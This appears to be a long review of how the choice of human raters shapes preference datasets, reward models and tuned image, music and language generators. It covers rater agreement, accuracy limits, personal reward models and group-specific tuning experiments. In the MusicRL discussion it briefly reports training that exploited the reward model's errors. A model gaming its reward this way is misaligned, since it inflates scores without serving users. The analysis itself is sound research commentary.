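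Example images can set a rating standard, just as written rules can. The raters for *Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for images, scored prompt adherence, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility in half-point steps. Their guide had 15 sample images for each of five score levels on each scale, 300 in all. Whoever picked those images largely decided what a high aesthetics score means. The raters could also compare images made for the same prompt while adjusting their scores. The reward model receives one image at a time and has no room for the guide, so it must learn the researchers' standard from the scores alone.

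A standard of musical "quality" can easily favour some styles over others. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to judge musicality by asking which clip sounded more like a finished, natural and professional piece. Their glossary lists "groovy", "steady" and "clean mix" as positive descriptions, and "repetitive", "chaotic" and "distorted" as negative ones. These terms are sensible for catching a music generator's failures, but plenty of techno and metal is repetitive or distorted on purpose. An annotator who loves either style and follows the glossary closely may have to mark down a clip they enjoy.

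Yao and colleagues had raters score coherence, memorability, the naturalness of the singer's breathing and phrasing, clarity of structure, and overall musicality, which they define partly as listening enjoyment. They say openly that these scores approximate a consensus of expert musicians and are not meant to represent personal taste. That consensus is reasonable to measure, as long as nobody later treats it as what listeners want.

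Information withheld from raters also matters. Huang and colleagues hid the prompts from their raters because they were testing automatic measures of music quality that do not take the prompt into account. An excellent bagpipe clip could therefore win a comparison even if the prompt was for solo piano. Grötschla and colleagues measured preference and match to the tags separately. They asked "What music clip do you prefer?" in half of their questions and which clip the tags described better in the other half.

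When users vote without instructions, researchers may decide afterwards what the votes measured. Ma and colleagues classify the Music Arena votes as judgments of musicality, but the voters had typed a prompt and may well have been choosing the clip that better followed it.

Written instructions also don't guarantee that raters will follow them. In CMI-Pref, musicality includes how a piece develops, and the protocol calls for a review of each sample's overall coherence. But the median listening time was 13.5 seconds per clip, while the median clip lasted 30 seconds and many lasted far longer. Ma and colleagues interpret this as annotators spending more time on difficult comparisons. That may be true, and a badly distorted clip doesn't take long to reject, but many of these votes must still reflect the opening of a piece much more than its structure.

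### The case for users, and who turns up to vote

Cideron and colleagues argue that developers should learn from users because paid raters differ from users. They borrow the term "ecological validity" from behavioural science, where it means how well a laboratory finding applies to ordinary life.

They call the first difference, in where raters and users live, the population gap. Musical taste varies between cultures, so a reward model trained on raters from a worldwide crowdsourcing service may learn preferences that users don't share.

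The motivation gap is that users visit a music generator to play with it, while paid raters have a job to finish. Researchers therefore have to give raters, but not users, specific instructions to get the judgements they want, and Cideron and colleagues point out that these instructions are a source of bias.

Kirstain and colleagues add that the person who wrote a prompt knows things about it that nobody else does. A prompt is often an incomplete description of a picture in the writer's head, so a crowd worker can check whether an image contains what the prompt mentions, but not whether it matches that picture. This seems to matter most for short or vague prompts, since an outsider should be able to judge an image nearly as well as the prompt's writer when the prompt specifies everything important.

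Cideron and colleagues note that datasets from paid raters often have fewer than 100,000 comparisons because of the cost, whereas a deployed system can collect far more. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because ranking several outputs yields many pairs. The hired raters for *ImageReward* produced 136,892 pairs in two months.

Users, however, select themselves. People who try an experimental music site are not a random sample of music listeners, and a recruitment post on Discord reaches only Discord users. Paid recruitment at least lets researchers set quotas or state exactly whom they admitted, as Grötschla and colleagues did. Cideron and colleagues do not break down their users by country, age or musical background, so readers can't check how far their data closed the population gap.

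Voting is also optional, which can distort the result even if the users are representative. Suppose 100 people hear two clips, and 50 prefer A and 50 prefer B. If 60% of those who prefer A vote but only 20% of those who prefer B do, the site records 30 votes for A and 10 for B. The fitted reward difference is ln 3, or about 1.10, the same as if three-quarters of all listeners preferred A.

Optional voting could instead improve the reward, if people who care more are more likely to vote. In the earlier 60/40 example, A won 57% of the votes because the minority's stronger feelings hardly counted. If the majority voted on 30% of pairs and the minority on 90%, A's share would fall to 32% and the reward would favour B. A log of trophies isn't enough to tell whether abstention helped or harmed the reward. Researchers would also need to ask a follow-up question to some of the people who didn't vote.

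The argument for having users as raters is also strongest when the developer tunes the same system for the same people, and it weakens when others reuse the data. *FestDPO*, published in September 2026, still uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, whose images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other generators of its time. The raters were users judging images made from their own prompts in 2023. They are no closer to today's users than any other outside group, and they never saw images from today's generators.

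### What happens when datasets are reused

Information about raters tends to get lost as data pass from one project to the next. *BalancedDPO* (2025) describes HPD v2, another large image dataset, as containing 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images, and *FestDPO* gives rounded versions of the same figures. Neither description identifies the raters or gives their instructions.

Pooling datasets can make the meaning of a score even less clear. Kim and colleagues trained TuneJury, a reward model for music, on Music Arena, MusicPrefs, AIME and SongEval together. It gives each clip a single number, which they call a music preference score. AIME supplied 12,480 of the 17,554 training pairs, so 71% of the comparisons came from young English-speaking Prolific participants.

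Those participants answered two different questions. If the training set kept AIME's even split between the questions, about 36% of TuneJury's training pairs record which clip fitted some tags better, whether or not anyone liked it. Kim and colleagues made the SongEval pairs themselves by matching songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point, so no musician compared the songs in a pair.

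Some such mismatches do little damage. TuneJury receives the MusicPrefs prompts even though the raters never saw them, but when Kim and colleagues blanked out those prompts, results on outside tests rose or fell by no more than three percentage points. Readers can spot a possible problem like this one from the records, but Kim and colleagues needed an experiment to find out that it was minor.

The same limit applies when two datasets disagree. AIME and MusicPrefs both include Riffusion, an early music generator, and versions of a rival, AudioLDM 2. The Bradley–Terry strengths that Huang and colleagues report for musicality imply that AudioLDM 2 should beat Riffusion about 56% of the time. Those that Grötschla and colleagues report for music preference imply that Riffusion should beat their two versions of AudioLDM 2 about 66% and 76% of the time.

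The difference between the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings and those of the young Prolific participants may not reflect different tastes, because the studies also differed in method. One group judged musicality and could declare a tie, while the other had to pick a favourite. One team wrote its prompts from descriptions of existing music and the other from sets of three tags. The teams may also have used different versions of AudioLDM 2, and a 56% win rate is close enough to even that chance could explain it. To find out how much the raters themselves contribute to the difference, researchers have to give the same outputs and the same question to different people, or to the same person twice.

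## Repeated ratings and personal models: how much raters differ

Published figures for how often two people choose the same output range from 60% to 77%. The lowest comes from Cideron and colleagues, whose team matched MusicLM users' choices 60% of the time. They contrast this with an estimated 73–77% for OpenAI's summary comparisons and attribute the difference to the subjectivity of musical taste.

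Ma and colleagues' CMI-Pref, also a music dataset, makes that explanation doubtful. A second annotation matched its original labels 75.2% of the time on musicality and 75.0% on prompt adherence, about as often as for summaries. If taste alone held agreement on music down to 60%, agreement on musicality should not reach 75%. Agreement was also no higher on whether a clip fits its prompt than on whether it is good, though one might expect it to be.

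Differences in study design could explain much of the gap. The MusicLM figure compares a user who wrote or chose the prompt with an outsider who didn't. CMI-Pref's annotators were all outsiders, and they had a glossary of good and bad qualities. Shared instructions can raise agreement without changing anyone's taste, as in the red bicycle example.

The choice of pairs also affects the agreement rate. Both clips in a MusicLM pair came from the same generator, so they were probably closer in quality than clips from a good generator and a bad one would be. Suppose people agree 90% of the time on easy pairs and 55% on close ones. With the same raters, agreement would be 67% if one-third of the pairs were easy and 78% if two-thirds were. A tie option also changes the rate, because a tie from one rater and a win from the other may count as a mismatch. So we can't use the four percentages to rank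 music against text, or one group of raters against another.

### What agreement implies for accuracy

An agreement rate does limit how accurate a reward model can be, provided that both raters come from the same population. A model that gives everyone the same score can do no better on a pair than side with the majority. Let p be the share of people who prefer the more popular output, and let d = 2p − 1 be the majority's lead. Then, for that pair,

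chance that two people agree = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + d²) / 2

best possible accuracy = p = (1 + d) / 2

Agreement depends on the average of d² over all pairs, while the best possible accuracy depends on the average of d. If agreement is 60%, the average of d² is 0.2, but the average of d could be anything from 0.2 to 0.447 (the square root of 0.2). The best possible accuracy is therefore between 60% and 72.4%.

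| How the disagreement is spread | Agreement rate | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of pairs unanimous, 80% evenly split | 60% | 60% |
| Half the pairs split 82 to 18, half evenly split | 60% | 66% |
| Every pair split 72 to 28 | 60% | 72% |

The lower limit holds because a predictor that copied one randomly chosen rater would be right 60% of the time, and siding with the majority is never worse than that. The upper limit is reached when every pair has the same lead, because numbers with a fixed average square have the highest average when they are all equal.

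If raters agree with each other at rate a, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting their choices is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. That maximum is between 75% and 85% for an agreement rate of 75%, and between 73% and 84% for the InstructGPT contractors' rate of 72.6%. A reward model that scored 72.4% on those contractors may therefore have had some room to improve.

Cideron and colleagues' reward model was right on 60% of 15,000 held-out choices. That matches the best possible accuracy in the first row of the table and is 12 points below the figure in the last row. The team judged only 156 pairs, so the sampling error is nearly eight points either way, which widens the range for the best possible accuracy to between 52% and 80%.

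The team also didn't come from the same population as the users, so its accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on how well users' choices can be predicted. Those choices might be perfectly predictable from the prompt and the clips, and the team members might have been poor at guessing what users wanted. The team's accuracy still sets a lower limit, since it predicted users' choices correctly about 60% of the time. The match between the two 60% figures is therefore weak evidence that the reward model had learned all it could.

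### Differences between groups

An agreement rate doesn't show who disagrees with whom. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) examined whether judgements of harmful images vary with gender, age and ethnicity. Its dataset, DIVE, has raters from 30 groups of similar size, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The main analysis uses ratings from 637 people recruited through Prolific, who each rated about 50 of 1,000 images shown with their prompts. Each image received about 32 ratings.

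The raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the chance that a rater from the first group scored an image as more harmful than a rater from the second. A figure of 50% would mean no difference between the groups.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 55% | 52% |
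| Black against White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z against Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All of these differences were statistically significant but small, and the one for age was negligible. They shrank when raters estimated other people's reactions, which fits Coyne's point that the wording of a question can determine whose view a rating reflects.

Most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than demographic groups. The raters' overall reliability was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. The highest ratio was 1.39, for Black raters from Generation Z. If that group's agreement with outsiders was near the overall 0.24, its members agreed with one another at only about 0.33. Knowing someone's gender, age and ethnicity would still leave most of their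 ratings unexplained.

The low reliability is partly due to the study's design. Rastogi and colleagues took their images from an earlier dataset, in which five raters trained in safety policy had judged each image, and favoured the images that had split those raters most evenly. Images that everyone agrees on would have raised the reliability.

Small average differences between groups can still change a decision near a threshold. To imitate an ordinary safety review, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, then compared each average with a threshold. Of the 450 images related to bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5–6%) that the panel of other raters usually passed. Some of this is probably chance, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image. Repeated draws of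 five mostly reuse the same people's ratings, so they can't average out the effect of who happened to rate the image.

For text, the evidence on groups is less direct. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used two datasets in which people talk to chatbots and choose between the replies. PRISM has about 1,400 people and 57,900 preference pairs, with replies from 21 language models. The English-language part of Community Alignment that they used has about 770 people and 137,000 pairs.

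The researchers trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, so that each person's choices were in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for five. They then compared how accurately the two sets of models predicted those choices. In Community Alignment, facts about the users were the second most important kind of feature for explaining the gap in accuracy, mainly because the models did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. In PRISM, facts about the users mattered only modestly.

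Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain the Community Alignment result. But nearly all the people in that education group were recruited in a second wave, so the result could reflect the recruitment wave rather than education. Noisier choices would also produce a similar gap, because a model can memorise random choices in its training data but can't predict new ones. The analysis also measures how a reward model behaves, not how much two groups disagree about the same reply. PRISM is poorly suited to measuring that disagreement because its users judged replies in their own conversations.

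### Is the disagreement just inattention?

One way to test this explanation is to work out how much carelessness it would need. Suppose that everyone has identical tastes, but that a share c of choices are random clicks. Two people then agree with probability

(1 + (1 − c)²) / 2

An agreement rate of 75% would require 29% of clicks to be random, and a rate of 60% would require 55%. If Cideron and colleagues' team had judged carefully and only the users were careless, 80% of the users' choices would have to be random to produce the 60% rate. That seems too much carelessness for people who had listened to both clips and then chosen to award an optional trophy. But users who hear no difference between two clips and pick one anyway also choose at random, so they could still account for many of the random choices.

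DIVE checks this more directly. Rastogi and colleagues used attention checks to identify low-quality raters and excluded them from the main results. The full dataset contains 35,164 evaluations and the main analysis 31,980, so the exclusions seem to have removed about 9%. Even without these raters, reliability was 0.24. But attention checks can miss people who are tired, and a rater who worked through 50 distressing images in about 37 minutes may well have been tired.

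Carelessness could also create a false difference between groups. If most honest ratings are low, careless ratings scattered across the scale will raise a group's average, making the more careless group look more sensitive to harm. But they will also lower agreement within the group. Black raters gave higher harm scores than White raters and agreed with one another more than with outsiders, by a ratio of 1.12. Greater carelessness among Black raters could explain their higher scores but not their higher agreement.

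Many disagreements may instead come from pairs that people consider about equal. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had about 200 people rate images on a continuous slider with five labelled points, from bad to excellent. They counted any difference between two of a person's ratings as a preference. When they dropped pairs with close ratings, the accuracy of their reward model rose from 66% to nearly 80%, and a shared reward model also improved. This suggests that many of the errors were on pairs where the rater hardly had a preference, which is closer to the first row of the accuracy table than to the last.

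The best way to check whether people are clicking at random is to ask each person the same question twice, as Saravanan and colleagues propose. If that isn't possible, researchers can test whether a person's earlier choices help to predict later ones, since random clicks would not.

### What a personal reward model can detect

A personal reward model uses a user's earlier choices to predict their next ones. It can beat the best shared score only if some people reliably prefer what the majority rejects, so an advantage over that score is evidence of this kind of disagreement. In each of the three populations described in the theory section, clip A gets 60% of the votes, and a shared score that favours A is right 60% of the time. A perfect personal model would be right every time in the divided population, where everyone has a firm favourite. It would still be right only 60% of the time in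 the other two, because earlier choices don't help predict a coin toss or an unsure person's next choice.

The largest gain on ordinary users' choices comes from *Personalize at Test Time*, the 2026 study of 631 heavy Pick-a-Pic users. It describes each image with 50 numbers, which summarise about 512 visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. Each user has a weight for each number, and the user's reward for an image is the weighted sum.

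Suppose each image is described by only two numbers, one for looking painted and one for darkness. Image A scores 1.0 and 0.2, and image B scores 0.3 and 0.8. A user with weights of 2 and 1 gives A a reward of 2.2 and B a reward of 1.4, so the user has a 69% chance of choosing A. A user with weights of −1 and 1 gives A −0.8 and B 0.5, and has a 79% chance of choosing B. Training fits the weights to each user's choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. To limit overfitting when a user has made few choices, it starts from the weights that best fit all users together and penalises departures from them.

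Personal weights predicted 77.1% of the 50 held-out choices per user, compared with 69.5% for a single set of weights shared by everyone. The shared weights are a good baseline because they use the same 50 numbers and are learned from the same users.

Pick-a-Pic keeps the winning image on the screen, so one picture can win several comparisons, and this may inflate the result. The description of the test does not rule out that some of a picture's wins were in the training data and others in the test data. A personal model could then score well partly by learning that the user liked that picture. A model with fifty weights has limited room to memorise pictures, but keeping all comparisons for a prompt on the same side of the split would remove the doubt.

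Two other studies used Pick-a-Pic with much shorter histories. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model that can process images on the choices of 2,267 users, then tested it on 70 others. Given eight earlier choices by a new user, the model predicted 61.7% of that user's other choices. PickScore, which doesn't use information about the user, predicted 57.7% when trained on the same data. Some of the difference may come from the larger underlying model rather than the history.

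Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, had one model write explanations of a user's earlier choices. A second model, PIGReward, turned those explanations into criteria for that user and scored new images against them. With eight earlier choices, PIGReward reached 63.8% on Pick-a-Pic, compared with 59.9% for the best model without a user's history.

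The table compares these results with two more, on datasets built to study individual taste.

| Study and dataset | History per person | Personal model | Comparison without history | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalize at Test Time*, Pick-a-Pic | 11 or more choices | 77.1% | 69.5% | 7.6 |
| Mo and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic | 8 choices | 61.7% | 57.7% | 4.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic | 8 choices | 63.8% | 59.9% | 3.9 |
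| Lee and colleagues, PIGBench | 5 to 15 samples | 84.9% | 67.9% | 17.0 |
| Maerten and colleagues, PAMELA | 15 ratings | 66.3% | 64.3% | 2.0 |

The accuracies vary widely even within Pick-a-Pic, and so do those of the shared scores, which suggests that some test sets were easier. In Lee and colleagues' test, PickScore got 51.0%, barely better than guessing, although it was trained on choices from the same site. Gains over the shared scores are therefore a better guide than the accuracies, but they also depend on how strong the shared score was.

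The 17-point gain on PIGBench reflects how Lee and colleagues built the dataset. They took deliberately vague prompts, had a language model expand each into four different scenes, and removed sets of images that seemed unlikely to divide people. Annotators then ranked the four images in each set, which produced 75 user records. Most of the reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/106, so there were probably about 106 test pairs. Even with so few pairs, the gain is too large to be chance. It shows that histories are very useful when the images differ in ways that divide people, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary images do.

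People are not much better than models at predicting a user's preferences. Mo and colleagues showed ten human experts a user's earlier choices and asked them to predict that user's preference in 200 test cases. The experts were right 57.6% of the time, about as often as PickScore was on the full test set with no history, and close to the 60% that Cideron's team managed for music, also without history. Models found some pattern in the same users' choices, so an outsider's failure to match a user is poor evidence that the user chose at random.

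### How much history a model needs

PAMELA, Maerten and colleagues' dataset, contains about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators. About 15 people rated each image, so different people's ratings of the same image can be compared. For a new user, the personal model uses the user's ratings of 15 images to find the five people in its training data with the most similar tastes, then combines what it has learned about them.

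The two-point gain in the table is fragile. It is measured against HPSv3, a shared reward model trained on other people's judgments of other images, so some of it may reflect what PAMELA's raters have in common rather than their individual tastes. The gain was also measured with 15 images per person, the setting that scored best on the test set. With 20 or 25 images, accuracy fell to 65.1%, less than a point above HPSv3, although more information about a person should not make their choices harder to predict. Such swings are unsurprising with 27 new users in the test.

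A better comparison is between the personal model and the same model trained without user identities. Maerten and colleagues report this as an average over PAMELA and two other datasets, of artworks and photographs. Including identities raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.1% for people whose ratings were in the training data, but lowered it from 71.9% to 70.6% for new people. This suggests the model had learned something about the tastes of people in its training data, but 15 ratings from a new person were not enough to improve predictions for them with this method.

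Personal details such as age and gender are easier to collect than a history, but they helped little. Removing them from the full model lowered its score on new people by only 0.3 points, which fits the small group differences in DIVE. Rastogi and colleagues asked Gemma, a small language model, to rate images as a member of a given demographic group would. Its correlation with that group's ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, but the starting point was so low that any instruction to take a human point of view might have helped. A useful control would be to name the wrong group in the instruction and see whether the correlation still rises.

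Maerten and colleagues also ran a test limited to pairs of images that people ranked in opposite orders. Their model predicted the preferred image correctly 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people. They use 50% as the baseline because a ranking shared by everyone must be wrong for one side of each disagreement. That baseline is correct if the two sides are equally large, but if eight people prefer one image and two prefer the other, a shared ranking can be right for 80% of them.

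The other studies suggest that short histories can work. PIGReward's accuracy rose steadily as Lee and colleagues increased the number of earlier choices from one to eight. In *Personalize at Test Time*, personal weights added 5.5 to 7.9 points whether users had 11 to 20 training choices or more than 60. But those users had also helped train the shared part of the model, which gave them an advantage over new users. For a new user, the gain of about four points from eight choices is more realistic.

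### Whether people notice the difference

Better predictions matter to users only if they lead to better images. *Personalize at Test Time* used each person's weights to steer an image generator, and a language model, GPT-5.5, chose the results over the ordinary output 63.0% of the time. GPT-5.5 judged the images using a profile it had written from the user's recorded choices, so the result shows that the images fit the profile, but it is less certain that they fit the person.

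Maerten and colleagues used their model to revise 18 prompts for each of six people from the training data, then had those six compare the resulting images without knowing how each was made. Based on percentages calculated from the published ratings, a person would prefer an image tailored to them over the untailored original about 57% of the time, and over an image tailored to one of the other five about 54% of the time. They would also prefer an image tailored to someone else over the original about 53% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from changes that these six people liked in common.

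## Training experiments: what changes when the raters change

Raters who disagree about single outputs may still produce similar generative models, because training pools thousands of choices and many individual differences cancel out. To measure how much the choice of raters matters, researchers have to tune models on feedback from different people and compare the results. Ideally, only the raters would differ, but most experiments so far have changed something else too.

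### Music tuned on raters, on users and on both

Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicLM in three ways, using feedback from both selected raters and users. Their results date from 2024, and newer music generators have since surpassed all of these models.

- MusicRL-R learned from two scores added together: MuLan's automatic score for prompt adherence, and a sound-quality score learned from selected raters.
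- MusicRL-U learned from the reward model fitted to users' choices.
- MusicRL-RU started from MusicRL-R and trained for another 1,000 steps on the users' reward.

The training algorithm and its settings were the same each time. The team kept the step-10,000 version of MusicRL-R and the step-2,000 version of MusicRL-U. They picked these versions partly by listening to the music, so their own taste also affected the result.

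The raters chosen to compare the models had more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles of music. Each comparison used 101 prompts, and three raters scored each pair of clips, giving 303 ratings. They scored every clip from 1 to 5, taking into account prompt adherence, sound quality and overall appeal.

| Model | Reward | Win rate against MusicLM, without ties | Mean opinion score |
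|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | None | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | Automatic prompt adherence, plus quality from selected raters | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | Users' choices | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | The first reward, then the users' reward | 87% | 3.82 |

MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R in 66% of comparisons and MusicRL-U in 62%. It isn't clear which of the two single-stage models was better. MusicRL-R did better against MusicLM, but MusicRL-U did slightly better against MusicRL-RU, and the two had equal mean opinion scores.

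The users' reward seems to have added something that the other reward lacked. More training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the team had run MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps and preferred the version from halfway through. The two rewards did overlap somewhat, since each raised the mean opinion score by 0.47 on its own, but together they raised it by 0.75, less than the sum of 0.94. Raters' reluctance to give scores near the top of the scale may also have limited the combined gain.

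Cideron and colleagues tracked automatic scores for sound quality and prompt adherence during training, including in two runs that used only one half of MusicRL-R's reward.

| Reward used in training | Predicted sound quality, from 1 to 5 | MuLan score for prompt adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None (MusicLM) | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| Sound quality only | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Prompt adherence only | 4.1 | 0.71 |
| Both (MusicRL-R) | 4.4 | 0.71 |
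| Users' choices (MusicRL-U) | 4.0 | 0.55 |

Training on the users' reward raised sound quality from 3.5 to 4.0 and slightly lowered prompt adherence, from 0.58 to 0.55. Cideron and colleagues conclude that user feedback particularly improves audio quality. But training on prompt adherence alone raised quality more, to 4.1, even though that reward wasn't based on anyone's opinion of how the clips sounded. Quality may rise under almost any sensible reward for music, so the increase with the users' reward is weak evidence that users were choosing clips for their quality.

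After 10,000 steps of training on sound quality alone, the clips began to score lower on the users' reward model. Too much training on the users' reward also sharply reduced prompt adherence.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the raters

MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U differ in more than who supplied the feedback. Half of MusicRL-R's reward involved no raters, and the other half came from raters' scores for sound quality alone. MusicRL-U's reward came from 285,000 choices that users made between clips without instructions. Any difference between the two models could come from the type of reward, the amount of data or the instructions, even if the users and the selected raters had identical tastes.

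Selected raters also judged the outcome. They had to consider three things, and MusicRL-R's reward measured two of them, which should have favoured MusicRL-R. MusicRL-U still matched MusicRL-R's mean opinion score, and it might have done better with users as judges.

The users' reward model predicts a more favourable result. Training raised the average score from −1.5 to more than 1.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of three units implies that a user would choose the tuned model's clip about 95% of the time, compared with the 74% win rate that selected raters gave it. Nobody checked this prediction by asking users. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between users and raters, and some probably comes from training that exploited the reward model's errors.

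A cleaner experiment would ask users and selected raters the same question about the same clips, train a separate reward model on an equal number of choices from each group, and use each model to tune a generator. Both groups would then judge both generators. If each group preferred the generator tuned on its own choices, the difference between the generators would probably be due to the raters.

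### Language models tuned on different social groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closer to changing only the raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five responses that a language model without safety training gave to prompts related to gender. They rated each response on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their answers differed in 85% of cases.

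They then used DPO to tune separate language models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. They repeated this with seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the results.

| Groups compared | How they rated the responses | How the tuned models differed |
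|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men saw 18% less toxicity | Women's models scored 0.035 lower on toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives saw about 27% more emotional awareness | Liberals' models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black participants | Black participants saw 44% more emotional awareness | White participants' models scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |

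The percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally estimates odds, so average ratings probably differed by less than these percentages. An 18% reduction in odds would turn a 50% chance of a higher toxicity rating into a 45% chance.

All three differences between the tuned models were statistically significant and consistent across the seven language models, but they were small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no tuning, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. Raters within each group also disagreed considerably. The reliability of their toxicity ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

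Models trained on ratings from the groups who saw more emotional awareness in the responses scored lower on it. This may be because those groups rated more leniently, and training improves a model less when raters give mediocre replies high marks.

Another possibility is that the judge's standards differed from the raters'. Ali and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied a single standard of emotional awareness to every model. If Black participants valued a kind of reply that GPT-4o-mini doesn't rate as emotionally aware, a model that learned their preference perfectly would score lower. The experiment is good evidence that changing the raters changes the model, but much weaker evidence that one group's feedback produces a more emotionally aware model, because the groups never judged the results.

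### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

Ali and colleagues also kept the same raters and varied the method for combining their toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each method lowered toxicity compared with no tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
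| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

The amount of training data could explain part of the result. The full set has 5,475 toxicity ratings, while keeping one rating per response leaves at most 1,761. If raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, requiring unanimity would leave only about 260, and a model trained on them probably learned little.

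Comparing averages with the first rater's rating largely avoids this problem, because both give one number per response. Averaging still did much better, so the extra ratings were useful. But averaging also cancels out careless ratings, and it doesn't keep a minority's view separate. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for asking several people than for any particular way of representing minorities.

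A model can also become less toxic without representing raters better. If most raters found a response harmless, a model that keeps producing such responses is following the majority correctly. A method that removes more toxicity may suit a developer whose goal is safety, but the experiment did not measure whether any group of raters felt better represented by it.

The rating scale made less difference. Ali and colleagues merged the five possible answers into three, then into two with neutral answers removed. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five levels, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Participants had used the five-point scale throughout, so this measures the effect of discarding detail after collection. People given only two options might have answered differently.

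Ali and colleagues found that the training algorithm mattered more than the rating scale or the raters' social group. They trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, using either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that *Flow-GRPO* adapts to images. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. Two companies with identical raters but different algorithms could therefore end up with noticeably different models.

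### Traces on unrelated topics

Ali and colleagues also checked whether the choice of raters for one subject affected a model's behaviour on another. The models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, nor did the models tuned on the other groups' emotional-awareness ratings differ significantly in toxicity.

Any real difference in emotional awareness between the models tuned on women's ratings and those tuned on men's would probably have been too small to detect. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.243 and raised emotional awareness by 0.068. At the same ratio, the 0.035 gap in toxicity between the women's and men's models would produce a gap of only about 0.01 in emotional awareness.

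The checks in the other direction are more informative. Tuning on emotional-awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 and lowered toxicity by about 0.146. If group differences carried over at that ratio, the political and ethnic gaps in emotional awareness would have produced toxicity gaps of more than 0.08, larger than any group difference the study detected.

A small exploratory experiment tested whether raters' influence appears on topics much further from the training conversations. Researchers took about 600 preference pairs from PRISM users in each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used only conversations in which users had not been steered towards values or controversial subjects. They tuned a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter language model on each country's pairs and gave every copy survey questions about social and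 political issues.

None of the copies reliably matched its own country's opinions better than other countries'. All four came closest to American and British opinion, which suggests that the original language model's leanings had more effect than 600 pairs of feedback. The American and British copies differed slightly in style; for example, the American one used more colons and the British one more question marks. A classifier that used 22 stylistic features to tell their texts apart was right only about 53% of the time.

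This doesn't rule out transfer in larger models or with more feedback. The style differences are also hard to attribute to nationality, because people in the two countries wrote different prompts and two training runs can differ by chance. Tuning two copies of the model on separate halves of the American data would show how much difference to expect when the country stays the same.

### Biases that the raters share

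Comparing groups can't reveal a bias that all the groups share. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) studied this kind of bias by introducing it deliberately. They ended each response in an existing dataset with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 raters who cared about the quality of the response but also favoured certain names by known amounts.

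The average lean was about 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A simulated rater with that lean, choosing between two equally good responses, would pick the one with the favoured kind of name 73% of the time, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The language model started out equally likely to use either kind, but after ordinary DPO it used the favoured kind 96% of the time, or odds of 24 to 1. Tuning can exaggerate a preference in this way when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak.

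Ferrara and colleagues try to remove such biases by giving each rater k a bias term, θₖ:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ · (δ(A) − δ(B)))

Here δ is 1 if an output has the attribute in question, such as a certain kind of name, and 0 if it doesn't. When both outputs have the attribute, the bias term disappears, leaving the ordinary formula. When only the winner has it and the rater is biased towards it, the bias term accounts for part of the win, so the vote has less effect on training.

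The votes cannot determine the overall level of bias. If every rater's θ falls by 1 and r rises by 1 for every output with the attribute, the formula predicts the same votes. The votes therefore cannot show whether people rightly value the attribute or are all equally biased towards it. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes do determine how much more biased one rater is than another, if the raters have enough comparisons in common. A developer has to decide how often the tuned model should show the attribute, and Ferrara and colleagues describe this decision as normative. Their method keeps the original model's rate by default, but the developer can set a different target.

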